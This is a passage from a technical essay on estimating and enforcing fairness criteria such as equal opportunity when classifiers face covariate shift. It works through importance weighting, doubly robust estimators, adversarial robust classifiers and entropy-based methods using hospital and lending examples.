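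That work did not involve covariate shift. With importance weights, the same argument should apply, but with the weighted variance. Suppose the hospital tolerates a gap of 0.05 in either direction and trains a classifier whose estimated gap is exactly 0.05. With a standard error of 0.13, the true gap exceeds the tolerance in about 70% of samples. This is more than half because noise this large often pushes the gap past the limit in the other direction. Equalized odds adds a constraint on false positive rates. If two one-sided constraints both bind and their errors are independent, the classifier satisfies both only a quarter of the time.

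An obvious remedy is to add a safety margin. Xue and colleagues tightened the constraint by a multiple of its standard error, and their classifiers satisfied demographic parity about as often as intended. Raising that frequency from 50% to 95% increased the classification error by about two percentage points. This is a small increase, but their constraint compared positive prediction rates, which use everyone in a group. In the hospital's case, the margin for 95% confidence would be about 0.21, four times the tolerance. By the variance formula, a classifier could meet the tightened constraint only if its true positive rate were above roughly 99% or below roughly 1%, because T(1 − T) is small enough only in those ranges. The margin would therefore push training towards classifiers that flag nearly everyone or nearly no one.

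Flexible models can also overfit the constraint, just as they overfit the loss. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, treat training as a game between two players. One fits the classifier to the training data, and the other sets the penalty for violating each constraint. They propose giving the second player a separate labelled validation set. How well the constraints carry over to new people then depends on the size of that set and the number of constraints, rather than on the classifier's complexity. In their experiments, constraints carried over better with this method.

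Ideally, the hospital would validate on a labelled sample of the target, but it doesn't have one. It can hold out half of the source records and weight them, but this leaves only 20 ill minority patients for validation, with an effective sample size of about 7. A test on census data with no deliberate shift suggests how small that is. In that test, reported in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints with Applications to Fairness, Recall, Churn, and Other Goals* (2018), the constraint for black people rested on 345 positive training examples and 42 positive validation examples. The method cut the violation on the training data from 0.080 to 0.018, but on the test data the violation was no lower than for a classifier trained without constraints.

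Missing target labels also make tuning harder. Every fair training method has settings to choose, such as the strength of a penalty, and the natural way to choose them is to compare results on labelled target data. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that they could not do this properly, so they chose the strength of their L2 penalty as if there were no shift. The alternative is to compare weighted estimates of the gap on source data, but this can favour a setting whose estimate is low by chance. Suppose the hospital tries ten settings, each producing a classifier with a true gap of 0.17. If the estimates were independent, there would be a 75% chance that at least one fell below 0.05. The real chance is lower because all ten estimates use the same 40 patients, so their errors tend to agree. But if the errors agree, we learn little from comparing the estimates about whether any of the classifiers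 is fair.

### Demographic parity does not need the label

These problems don't apply to demographic parity in the same way, because it averages over everyone in a group. The hospital can check it by counting the flags in each group of its unlabelled target sample. Rezaei and colleagues point out that, in training, the constraint is linear in the classifier's predictions because the people to average over are known.

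A true positive rate is also linear in the predictions when labels are available. Without target labels, each prediction has to be multiplied by a guess at the person's label, and that guess has to be worked out too. The training problem therefore loses its simple form, and Rezaei and colleagues let an adversary supply the missing labels.

Estimates of demographic parity also have sampling noise. If the classifier flags 28% of each group, the gap in flagging rates has a standard error of about 0.067 with 500 target patients, 50 of them from the minority, and 0.021 with 5,000 patients and the same minority share. The hospital can reduce this noise by collecting data on more target patients, because demographic parity doesn't require labels. Although this makes demographic parity a tempting substitute for criteria that do, it is a different criterion and has the defects that Hardt and colleagues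 identified.

### Predicting the labels instead

Weighting carries source labels over to the target by changing how much each record counts. The lender can also carry them over by fitting a model m̂(x, a) of the probability P(Y = 1 | x, a) to the source data and applying it to target people:

$$\hat T_a^{\text{model}} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{target},\,a_j=a} \hat m_j\,\hat y_j}{\sum_{j \in \text{target},\,a_j=a} \hat m_j}$$

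Each target applicant counts as a fraction of a positive. An applicant with a 30% chance of repaying adds 0.3 to the denominator of the ratio, and also to the numerator if the classifier approves them. This method uses no importance weights, so no single record can dominate through its weight. Only m̂ has to be correct; *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021) emphasises that the classifier being evaluated need not be.

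If m̂ is wrong for the kinds of people in the target population, the estimate can be biased, and more target data will make it more precise but not more accurate. In the lending example, if the model gives group B's applicants with x = 0 a repayment probability of 0.25 instead of 0.20, the estimated number of repayers among them rises from 140 to 175 per 1,000 group B applicants. The group's estimated true positive rate then falls from 0.63 to 0.58. If m̂ were off by the same proportion for the whole group, the error would cancel out of the ratio, so the harmful errors are those that differ between approved and refused people.

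Such errors are likely when the classifier is also based on m̂, because it approves people whose estimated probability is high, and some of those estimates are high by mistake. The ratio then includes too many positives among the approved, which makes the classifier look better at finding positives than it is. If this overestimate is larger in one group than in the other, the estimated gap between them is also wrong.

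A precise but wrong estimate is arguably worse than a noisy one. In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) ran a simulation with 400 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled people. They tested an older method that imputed labels from the classifier's score, assuming a particular mathematical form for the relation between score and label. When that form was wrong, the method substantially understated the gap in true positive rates, and its 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time. With 1,000 labels, the intervals narrowed around the wrong value and contained the true gap less than 40% of the time.

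Gao and Gronsbell fit a more flexible model within each group and add the classifier's own decision to its inputs. The fitting equations then force the model's errors to average almost exactly zero among approved people and among refused people, which removes the harmful kind of bias even if the model is wrong in other respects. They used the method to audit a classifier that detects depression from hospital discharge summaries, with labels for 872 patients and none for 28,766. Compared with using the labelled patients alone, the method reduced the variance of the estimated gaps in true and false positive rates between white and non-white patients by at least 43.5%.

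The guarantee requires the labelled patients to be a random sample of the same population as the unlabelled ones. Under covariate shift, errors that average to zero over the source may not average to zero over the target. To make the target average zero, the hospital would have to fit the model with importance weights.

### Combining the model with the weights

The doubly robust estimator uses the model for a first estimate and the weights to correct it. In the version of Steingrimsson and colleagues, restricted to one group, it is

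$$\hat T_a^{\text{DR}} = \frac{\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{j \in \text{target}} \hat m_j\,\hat y_j + \frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{i \in \text{source}} \hat w_i\,\hat y_i\,(y_i - \hat m_i)}{\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{j \in \text{target}} \hat m_j + \frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{i \in \text{source}} \hat w_i\,(y_i - \hat m_i)}$$

where all four sums run over members of group a, and n_T and n_S are the sizes of the full samples. The source sums measure how far the model misses the known labels, and the weights convert those misses to the target's mix of people. If the model is right, the misses average zero and the weights hardly matter. If the weights are right, the correction removes the model's bias.

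With unlimited data, the bias that remains is

$$\frac{E_{\text{source}}\big[\mathbf{1}(A=a)\,(\hat w - w)(m - \hat m)(\hat Y - T_a)\big]}{D}$$

where m is the true probability and D is the limit of the estimator's denominator, which is close to the target share of positives from group a. The two errors are multiplied together, so the bias vanishes if either is zero and is small if both are small. The table gives the estimates for group B in the lending example, where the true rate is 0.632. The wrong model uses 0.25 instead of 0.20 at x = 0, and the wrong weights use 1.3 instead of 1.4.

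| | Both right | Model wrong | Weights wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.649 | 0.649 |
| Model only | 0.632 | 0.578 | 0.632 | 0.578 |
| Doubly robust | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.627 |

*Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) describes another advantage of the product when estimating overall loss. Flexible machine learning models usually converge more slowly than n^(−1/2), and an estimate that relies on one such model converges at the same slow rate. If both models converge faster than n^(−1/4), the product of their errors shrinks faster than n^(−1/2) and becomes negligible compared with sampling noise in large samples.

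But large weights still inflate the variance of the doubly robust estimator. If the weights are known, the model is correct and unlabelled target data are unlimited, a source record adds w²m(1 − m)(Ŷ − T)² to the variance on average, compared with w²m(Ŷ − T)² under plain weighting. The extra factor of 1 − m nearly eliminates the noise from people who were almost sure to be positive, but barely reduces the noise from unlikely positives, such as the ill patients whom the classifier missed. For group B, the variance is 32% lower than under plain weighting.

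The hospital would gain less from a poor model. Say half of flagged patients and 8% of the others are ill. If m̂ contained no more information than the flag, the standard error of the minority's true positive rate would fall from 0.12 to about 0.11. A reduction as large as the one in the depression audit would bring it to 0.09. Both reductions are useful, but 40 patients would still be a small sample.

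Morrison and colleagues' application to lung cancer shows the trade-off in real data. They took 25,825 participants from the CT-scan arm of a screening trial and fitted a prediction model to half of them. They used the other half to estimate how well the model would perform among all Americans eligible for screening, represented by 189 people in a national survey. All three methods gave similar estimates of the average squared error of the predicted risks, between 0.049 and 0.052. The standard error was 0.0075 with weights only, 0.0067 for the doubly robust estimator and 0.0049 with the outcome model only. Using only the outcome model was therefore the most precise method, but it relies entirely on that model being correct. In their simulations, all three methods were biased when the weighting model and the outcome model were both wrong.

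Having one correct model also protects confidence intervals less than it protects the estimate. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025), which studies related estimators for unfairness in datasets, notes that the estimate can converge to the truth even if one model stays wrong, but that this alone does not make the usual interval valid. All these methods also assume that P(Y | X, A) is the same in both populations, which nobody can test without target outcomes, as Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023) stress in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*.

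### When source labels are missing too

A lender usually learns whether people repay only if it gave them a loan. If the source labels come from loans that the current classifier approved, every known repayer was approved. The true positive rate computed from these labels is therefore 1 in both groups, whatever the true rates are. No importance weight can correct this, because the labelled records don't include the people who were refused but would have repaid.

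The situation is better if past decisions were less rigid. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study overall loss when a past decision determined which source labels exist. They assume that every kind of person had some chance π(x) of getting a label, and that among people with the same covariates the decision was unrelated to the outcome. Weighting each labelled record by w/π then corrects for both the shift and the missing labels. The second moment of these combined weights is E_source[w²/π]. If past lenders approved one in five self-employed women, each one with a known outcome counts five times before any correction for shift.

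Ulichney and Coston add an outcome model to make a doubly robust version. On intensive-care records, it tracked the true target loss more closely than methods that corrected only for shift or only for missing labels. This is encouraging, but they tested overall loss, not group true positive rates, which would have to be estimated from fewer records. They also assume the density ratio has an upper bound. The assumption about past decisions cannot be tested directly, and it fails if loan officers acted on something the records omit, such as an applicant's manner in an interview.

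### Fair thresholds depend on the target

For accuracy, a well-specified model makes weights unnecessary. The lender approves everyone whose probability of repaying is at least one half, and this rule is best in any population with the same P(Y | X, A). Equal opportunity has no such universal rule. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification*, derive the most accurate classifier that satisfies it exactly. Under mild conditions, it approves an applicant from group 1 or group 0 if the probability of repaying is at least

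$$t_1 = \frac{1}{2 - \theta/P(Y=1, A=1)} \quad\text{or}\quad t_0 = \frac{1}{2 + \theta/P(Y=1, A=0)}$$

respectively. With θ = 0 both thresholds are one half. Otherwise θ has to take the value that makes the two true positive rates equal, and those rates depend on how the covariates are distributed within each group. A lender that knew every repayment probability perfectly would still have to set new thresholds for each new population.

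The lending example shows how much the best fair rule can change between source and target. In the source, approving everyone with x = 1 is both the most accurate rule and a fair one. In the target, the same rule gives group A a true positive rate of 0.80 and group B a rate of 0.63. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants from each group and the lender can decide some cases by lot. The lender could raise B's rate to 0.80 by approving 320 applicants from B with x = 0, which would add 192 mistakes. Or it could lower A's rate to 0.63 by refusing 105 applicants from A with x = 1, which would add 63. Because the second option adds fewer mistakes, the most accurate fair rule refuses creditworthy applicants from A without approving any more applicants from B.

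To find θ, Chzhen and colleagues first fit the probabilities to labelled data. They then use the outcome-model formula to compute both groups' true positive rates on unlabelled data, and choose the θ that brings the two rates closest together. They prove that with enough data the resulting classifier is fair and as accurate as a fair classifier can be. The proof assumes both samples come from one population, but the first step estimates P(Y | X, A) and the second estimates the distribution of (X, A). Under covariate shift the lender can therefore use target data in the second step, provided the fitted probabilities are accurate for target applicants. For kinds of applicants who are rare in the source data, the lender has few labels for fitting or checking those probabilities.

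## What is gained by assuming the worst about the missing labels?

When a lender has few labels for some kind of applicant, an ordinary model extrapolates from other applicants, often with high confidence. The lender can instead assume the worst label probabilities consistent with the source data and train the classifier against those. This protects the lender from confident mistakes about unfamiliar applicants. It does much less for equal opportunity, because the assumed labels can imply a false gap between groups or hide a real one.

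### A game over the labels

Liu and Ziebart formulated this idea in 2014 as a game. One player, the predictor, chooses a probability P̂(y | x) for every kind of person, where x again includes group membership. The other player, an imaginary adversary, chooses label probabilities Q(y | x). The predictor tries to lower the log loss on the target and the adversary tries to raise it:

$$\min_{\hat P}\;\max_{Q}\;\; E_{x \sim \text{target}}\Big[-\sum_y Q(y \mid x)\,\log \hat P(y \mid x)\Big]$$

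The adversary's labels must reproduce certain averages of the source data:

$$E_{x \sim \text{source}}\Big[\sum_y Q(y \mid x)\,\phi(x,y)\Big] = E_{\text{source}}[\phi(X,Y)]$$

Here φ(x, y) is a list of features the engineer chooses, such as the label multiplied by income, by age and by debt. With these features, the adversary can change which source applicants repay, but not the total income of those who do.

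Against any fixed Q, the predictor gets the lowest log loss by setting P̂ equal to Q. The adversary therefore picks the least predictable labels it can, meaning those with the highest entropy on the target. Each kind of person counts in proportion to P_target(x) in the entropy and in proportion to P_source(x) in the constraint, so the solution contains the ratio of the two:

$$\hat P(1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\dfrac{P_{\text{source}}(x)}{P_{\text{target}}(x)}\;\theta\cdot\phi(x)\right)}$$

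where φ(x) is short for φ(x, 1) − φ(x, 0) and θ holds one coefficient per feature. This is logistic regression with the log-odds divided by the importance weight w. If θ·φ(x) is 2.2, a person with weight 1 gets a probability of 90%, a person with weight 10 gets 55%, and a person with weight 100 gets 50.5%.

Where the source density is zero, the prediction is exactly 50%, because the labels of people who never occur in the source don't affect any source average, and the adversary can make both labels equally likely. The formula therefore works without overlap, but its prediction for an applicant from an unseen region is uninformative. Where the target density approaches zero, predictions become almost certain, but this affects hardly anyone in the target.

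Training adjusts θ until the classifier's own predictions reproduce the source averages:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \text{step} \times \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi(x_i,y_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_y \hat P(y \mid x_i)\,\phi(x_i,y)\right)$$

Every source record counts once in this update, whatever its weight. A large weight only weakens the prediction for people of that kind.

Dividing the log-odds by a positive number never moves anyone across the 50% threshold. A lender who approves everyone above 50% will therefore make different decisions only if training produces a different θ.

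### Weighting as a special case

Suppose the adversary instead has to match weighted source averages on the target:

$$E_{x \sim \text{target}}\Big[\sum_y Q(y \mid x)\,\phi(x,y)\Big] = E_{\text{source}}[w(X)\,\phi(X,Y)]$$

The entropy and the constraint now both use the target density, so the ratio disappears from the formula. Liu and Ziebart prove that the result is ordinary logistic regression trained with importance weights. They say it relies on a much stronger assumption, that source statistics generalise fully to the target.

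That description is a little unfair to weighting. Under covariate shift and overlap, the true labels satisfy this constraint by the importance-weighting identity. The n weighted records may not estimate the right-hand side accurately, but with enough records they do, and the robust classifier then ignores information that the lender has.

*Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (Liu and Ziebart, 2017) compromises between the robust classifier and importance weighting by introducing a third distribution, P_gen, to which the engineer is willing to generalise. Training weights each source record by P_gen/P_source, and the formula multiplies the log-odds by P_gen/P_target. The method reduces to the robust classifier when P_gen is the source and to importance weighting when it is the target. The partial weights w^λ fall in between, with the log-odds divided by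 w^(1−λ), up to constant factors. In a simulation with 100 noisy points, the target log loss fell as P_gen widened from the source towards the target, then rose again at full weighting.

*Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) also splits the correction between source and target. If B is the largest importance weight, limiting the source weights to B/√D gives an error bound as small as importance weighting would give with D times as many records. But the bound is on the distance to the best achievable worst-case loss, and weaker assumptions about the target can raise that loss.

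### A guarantee for log loss

The robust classifier has a useful property that weighted training lacks. If Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities at x add up to 1, its log loss on the target is

$$E_{\text{target}}[-\log \hat P(Y \mid X)] = E_{\text{target}}[\log Z(X)] - \theta\cdot E_{\text{source}}[\phi(X,Y)]$$

provided that every kind of person in the source also occurs in the target. Dividing by w has turned a target average into a source average. The labels now matter only through averages that the adversary had to match, so the true labels and the adversary's labels give the same loss. That loss equals the average entropy of the predictions, which the lender can compute without target labels. With two classes it can't exceed one bit, the loss from answering 50% for everybody.

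All of this requires exact density ratios and exact source averages. Regularisation relaxes the match to those averages, and the entropy then becomes an upper bound on the loss.

In 2014 Liu and Ziebart tested the robust classifier on four datasets, drawing 50 biased source samples from each. Its average loss was below one bit on all four, while unweighted and weighted logistic regression both averaged more than one bit on three. On the fourth, which covers nursery school applications, ordinary extrapolation happened to be right, and both versions of logistic regression beat the robust classifier.

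The robust classifier's loss exceeded the one-bit limit in a later test on spam detection. In Liu and Ziebart's 2017 paper, it was 1.80 bits, compared with 0.97 for importance weighting. The test used 100 labelled emails and density ratios estimated by logistic regression. Errors in the ratios or in the source averages must have pushed the loss above the limit.

The classifier depends on the ratios w as much as weighting does, but errors in them have different effects. Overestimating w tenfold pushes a prediction towards 50%, which is at least safe, while underestimating it tenfold turns a probability of 60% into 98%.

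### The cost of caution

A classifier can achieve a low log loss just by avoiding confident predictions. Liu, Fathony and Ziebart (2017), in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift*, compared methods on a satellite-image dataset with seven classes. The robust classifier had a loss of 2.57 bits, against 13.27 for unweighted logistic regression and 8.95 for weighted. Guessing uniformly would have given 2.81 bits. The robust classifier was right in only 10% of cases, the same as unweighted logistic regression, but it was far less confident in its mistakes. Weighted logistic regression was right in 16%.

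Small shifts in many covariates make predictions especially vague. In the earlier example with twenty covariates, each shifted by half a standard deviation, half of the target population has a weight above 12. The formula divides the log-odds for these people by at least 12, so a prediction that would be 90% at weight 1 becomes 55% or less. Liu and Ziebart acknowledged in 2017 that their original method can be too conservative in high dimensions, and proposed letting the engineer declare that some features carry over to the target. This lowered the loss on spam data from 1.80 to 0.85 bits.

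Assuming the worst about the missing labels doesn't have to reduce accuracy. The same paper also replaces log loss with the share of mistakes. On spam data, this version was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a weighted support vector machine, a standard classifier.

Richer features also help by restricting the labels the adversary can choose, whereas in ordinary training they let the model fit more complicated patterns. In a simulated example, Liu, Fathony and Ziebart found that adding second- and third-order features lowered the entropy on the target from 0.93 to 0.73 bits and the log loss from 0.74 to 0.53, although the true boundary between the classes was a straight line. They also prove that, with a sufficiently rich kernel and exact density ratios, the classifier's target error approaches the lowest possible as the sample grows.

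### Adding a fairness penalty

Rezaei and colleagues extend the game to equal opportunity. They replace each unknown target label with the adversary's probability for it, which gives group a, either 0 or 1, an assumed true positive rate of

$$T_a^Q = \frac{1}{g_a}\,E_{\text{target}}\big[\mathbf{1}(A=a)\,Q(1 \mid X,A)\,\hat P(1 \mid X,A)\big]$$

where g_a is the estimated share of target people who belong to group a and are positive. The objective is then

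$$\min_{\hat P}\;\max_{Q}\;\; E_{\text{target}}\Big[-\sum_y Q(y \mid X,A)\,\log \hat P(y \mid X,A)\Big] + \mu\,\big(T_1^Q - T_0^Q\big)$$

Q must satisfy two sets of constraints. One is the match with source averages, as before. The other requires the right number of positives in each group of the target:

$$E_{\text{target}}\big[\mathbf{1}(A=a)\,Q(1 \mid X,A)\big] = g_a$$

Without a constraint that fixes the positives in each group a at g_a, the adversary could change a group's true positive rate by adding or removing positive labels. Because g_a is unknown, Rezaei and colleagues estimate it by first training the plain robust classifier and adding up its predictions in each group.

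Predictor and adversary no longer agree at the solution. With s₁ = 1/g₁ and s₀ = −1/g₀, they satisfy

$$\log\frac{\hat P}{1-\hat P} = \frac{\theta\cdot\phi(x)}{w(x,a)} + \lambda_a + \mu\,s_a\,\hat P, \qquad Q = \frac{\hat P}{1-\mu\,s_a\,\hat P\,(1-\hat P)}$$

where P̂ and Q are probabilities of a positive label, and λ_a enforces the number of positives in group a. If μ is positive, predictions for group 1 are lower than the assumed probabilities and those for group 0 are higher.

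The full procedure is:

1. Estimate the density ratios, and use the plain robust classifier to estimate g₀ and g₁.
2. Choose a value of μ. Start with a random θ and with λ₀ = λ₁ = 0.
3. Solve for P̂ for each person. P̂ appears on both sides of its equation, so this takes a binary search. Then calculate Q.
4. Update θ using the mismatch in source averages, and λ using the mismatch in the number of positives on the whole target sample. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until both settle.
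5. Calculate the assumed gap T₁^Q − T₀^Q, adjust μ and train again. A binary search finds the μ at which the gap is zero.

The search over μ assumes that the gap only increases or only decreases near zero. Rezaei and colleagues expect this to hold if the features and group totals constrain the adversary enough.

Demographic parity does not depend on Q or g. If the target sample has m₁ people in one group and m₀ in the other, each prediction P̂_j has a coefficient of 1/m₁ or −1/m₀ in the gap, so the constraint stays linear in P̂. For equal opportunity, the coefficient contains Q_j, which changes whenever P̂ does.

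### Fair against the adversary, unfair in fact

The search ends with zero unfairness under the adversary's labels. Rezaei and colleagues prove what form the solution takes, but neither their theorem nor its proof in the appendix bounds the unfairness under the true labels.

The guarantee for log loss doesn't extend to true positive rates. Log loss depends on the labels only through the matched source averages, but a true positive rate depends on which target people are positive, and the adversary can change that without changing those averages. The engineer could prevent this by adding a feature, w(x, a)·1(A = a)·ŷ·y, where ŷ is the classifier's decision. The adversary would then have to match the weighted source estimate of how many positives in the group the classifier approves. But this brings back that estimate's noise, which was the reason for avoiding weights.

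The game does imply a weak bound. If the true labels satisfy both sets of constraints, the adversary could have chosen them, so they can't give a higher value of the objective than Q does. Since the assumed gap is zero, this means

$$\mu \times \text{true gap} \;\le\; \text{log loss under } Q - \text{log loss under the true labels}$$

where the true gap is group 1's rate minus group 0's. If μ is 0.5 and the two losses are 0.6 and 0.5, group 1's rate can exceed group 0's by at most 0.2. The inequality places no limit on a gap in the other direction, and at μ = 0 it places no limit at all. The adversary is maximising a mixture of log loss and a signed gap, so its labels are not the worst case for fairness.

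Even this bound holds only if the estimated g_a is correct, and the method's caution makes that unlikely. In the hospital example, 20% of each group are ill, and the classifier flags 70% of the ill and 17.5% of the healthy. Suppose half of the minority's target patients are of a kind that is extremely rare in the source, which covers everyone else well. The plain robust classifier then estimates the probability of illness accurately for everyone else but puts it near 50% for each patient in the rare half.

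The hospital would conclude that 35% of the minority are ill. In the well-covered half, the assumed ill make up 10% of the minority, and the classifier flags 70% of them. In the rare half, they make up 25% of the minority, but assumed illness there is unrelated to the flag, so the classifier flags only 28% of them. The minority's assumed true positive rate is therefore 14/35, or 0.40, compared with 0.70 for the majority. The actual rates are equal, so training the classifier to close the assumed gap would make them unequal.

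The features matter too, even with exact weights and unlimited data. Return to the lending example, where repayment depends only on x. If the features are y and xy, the adversary has to match repayment rates only for the two groups combined. The plain robust classifier then gives these results:

| | Repayment at x = 1 | Repayment at x = 0 | True positive rate if x = 1 gets a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
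| Truth, group A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Assumed, group A | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Truth, group B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Assumed, group B | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.61 |

The assumed gap is 0.21 instead of 0.17. Separate features for each group would force the adversary to use the true repayment rates, but only because this example has a single binary covariate. With dozens of covariates, first-order features like those Rezaei and colleagues used allow many label assignments.

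The penalty also compares average probabilities, not decisions. Suppose every creditworthy applicant in the first group gets a probability of 0.6, while in the second group half get 0.9 and half get 0.3. The penalty is zero, but a lender who approves everyone above 0.5 accepts all the creditworthy applicants in the first group and only half in the second.

For applicants from an unseen region, the first term in the equation for P̂ disappears, and only terms that depend on the group remain. The plain classifier gives all these applicants a probability of 50%, while the fair version can give two applicants with identical covariates different probabilities solely because they belong to different groups.

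The density ratios add another source of error. Rezaei and colleagues estimated them from the first two principal components, the directions in which the covariates vary most. They had created the shift along the first component, an advantage a real lender wouldn't have. Even so, results on one dataset were very sensitive to the quality of the ratios. Across the experiments, the method usually had the smallest gap in true positive rates, so these failures are not inevitable. A lender could also apply the bounds of Chen and colleagues to this classifier.

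### Worst-case weights instead of worst-case labels

Du and Wu (2021), in *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias*, treat the weights, rather than the labels, as uncertain. They assume that the source is a biased sample of the target population and that a person's chance of selection, π(x, a), doesn't depend on the label. The correct weight is then proportional to 1/π. Their adversary keeps the observed source labels and picks selection probabilities within ε of the estimated ones to maximise the weighted loss.

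This addresses errors in estimating the weights, which Liu and Ziebart leave aside, but it doesn't address the instability of exact weights and can make it worse. If the estimated selection probability is 0.05 and ε is 0.04, the adversary can lower the probability to 0.01, which multiplies the record's weight by five.

This method of setting ε suits only small tables of categorical data. It estimates π by counting identical records and takes ε from the bound of Cortes and colleagues for that estimator. With 10,000 distinct source records and 90% confidence, ε = 0.05 would require the rarest record to appear about 4,900 times in the target sample. If it appears only once, ε is 3.5, which allows any probability.

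Du and Wu measure fairness by demographic parity, which they approximate with the weighted covariance between group membership and distance from the decision boundary. They argue that the resulting classifier is fair for every distribution within the error range. That doesn't follow from their optimisation, because the fairness constraint also restricts the adversary to selection probabilities under which the current classifier is already fair. A classifier could therefore satisfy the constraint even if it were unfair under most of the plausible probabilities. To guarantee fairness, the constraint would have to hold for all of them.

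Du and Wu tested the method on American and Dutch census data, predicting income with gender as the protected attribute. They biased one training sample by education and the other by marital status. The gap is the difference in positive prediction rates on test data, averaged over 20 runs.

| Method | US accuracy | US gap | Dutch accuracy | Dutch gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.788 | 0.123 | 0.682 | 0.101 |
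| With an unweighted fairness constraint | 0.762 | 0.096 | 0.662 | 0.099 |
| Worst-case weights, unweighted constraint | 0.788 | 0.105 | 0.688 | 0.081 |
| Worst-case weights, weighted constraint | 0.782 | 0.042 | 0.691 | 0.041 |
| The same without target data | 0.768 | 0.024 | 0.676 | 0.037 |

The gap fell below the 0.05 limit only when the fairness constraint used weights too, which supports correcting the constraint as well as the loss. But no comparison used ordinary estimated weights in both places, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the adversary helped with fairness. The version without target data groups the source records into 300 clusters and lets the adversary vary each cluster's weight around 1. It had smaller gaps than the version with target data, which is surprising if better knowledge of the target reduces the gap.

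With unlabelled target data, a lender can impose demographic parity without any weights, and Du and Wu leave equal opportunity to future work.

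## What can training on unlabelled target data add?

The robust classifier moves its predictions towards 50% for people who are rare in the source, while Havaldar and colleagues propose moving them away from 50%. They train on the source labels and add two loss terms computed only from unlabelled target records. The first rewards confident predictions, especially for people who are rare in the source, and the second makes the network's internal representations of the two groups more similar.

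### The weighted entropy term

The entropy of a prediction measures how undecided it is:

$$H(x) = -\sum_y \hat P(y \mid x)\,\log \hat P(y \mid x)$$

With natural logarithms, H is 0.69 for a prediction of 50%, 0.50 for 80% and 0.10 for 98%. Let r be the ratio of source to target density, which is 1/w. Write R for the average log loss in a population, and suppose that P(y | x) ≤ ε P̂(y | x) for both labels and everyone in the target. Then

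$$R_{\text{target}} \;\le\; R_{\text{source}} + \varepsilon\,E_{\text{target}}\big[e^{-r(X)}\,H(X)\big]$$

The factor exp(−r) is 0.90 for a kind of person ten times as common in the target as in the source, and almost zero for a kind ten times rarer in the target.

The proof is short. Let L(x) = −Σ P(y | x) log P̂(y | x), the expected log loss at x. A source average is a target average weighted by r, so

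$$\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{target}} - R_{\text{source}} &= E_{\text{target}}[(1-r)\,L] \\
&\le E_{\text{target}}[e^{-r}\,L] \\
&\le \varepsilon\,E_{\text{target}}[e^{-r}\,H]
\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses 1 − r ≤ exp(−r) and L ≥ 0. The third uses L ≤ εH, which follows from the definition of ε.

The published proof takes these two steps in the opposite order, so it multiplies an inequality by 1 − r, which is negative for people who are more common in the source, and the step fails. Swapping the steps fixes this error. The proof also has a second gap. Because the classifier doesn't use group membership, the proof requires P(Y | X) to be the same in both populations, but the paper assumes this only for P(Y | X, A). Defining r over (x, a) and requiring P(y | x, a) ≤ ε P̂(y | x) for each group closes this gap.

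### Does this escape the variance problem?

Havaldar and colleagues claim that their approximation to the target loss does not depend on the variance of the importance weights. Their evidence is a sampling bound. Take k candidate classifiers, n source records and m target records, replace ε with a fixed setting λ, and assume that losses and entropies never exceed 1. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the sampling error is at most

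$$\left(2\sqrt{2\log k} + 3\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2/\delta)}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt m}\right)$$

This bound depends on the size of the target sample and not on the importance weights, whereas the bound for weighted loss depends on the largest weight and the weights' second moment. With 100 classifiers, 1,000 source records, λ = 1 and the 50 target records that Havaldar and colleagues used in their main experiments, the entropy method's bound at 95% confidence is 1.8. The bound for weighted loss is 0.47 if the largest weight is 50 and the second moment is 3. The entropy method would need about 6,000 target records to match that. If the second moment were 148, as in the example with twenty covariates, the bound for weighted loss would be at least 1.5, while the entropy method's would fall to 0.33 with unlimited target data.

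The claim is correct about sampling error when the density ratio is known. But the weighted average estimates the target loss, while the new objective estimates an upper bound on it. More data brings the objective closer to that bound but does not shrink the gap between the bound and the target loss.

The bound is loose even without a shift, when r is 1 everywhere and the two losses are equal. It still adds exp(−1), or 0.37, times ε times the average entropy. In the lending example, a classifier that gives the true probabilities of 80% and 20% has ε = 1 and a log loss of 0.50. The bound is 0.68, barely below the 0.69 that a lender would get by answering 50% for everyone. A shift can't reduce the average of the factor exp(−r) below 0.37, because exp(−r) is convex and r averages at most 1 over the target. Under a large shift, the factor approaches 1. With twenty shifted covariates, it is above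 0.92 for half of the target, so the added term is close to unweighted entropy.

The larger difficulty is ε. It can't be below 1, since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, and it grows when the classifier becomes confident without good reason. Consider applicants of whom 80% repay:

| Predicted chance of repaying | Entropy | Smallest valid ε | True log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
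| 98% | 0.10 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 2% | 0.10 | 40 | 3.13 |

Moving the prediction from 80% to either 98% or 2% lowers the entropy by the same amount, and both moves increase the true loss. The inequality still holds because ε rises to compensate, but training holds λ fixed, so it rewards both moves equally. The source loss outweighs this reward if the source has many records of such people, but little counteracts it if the source has few.

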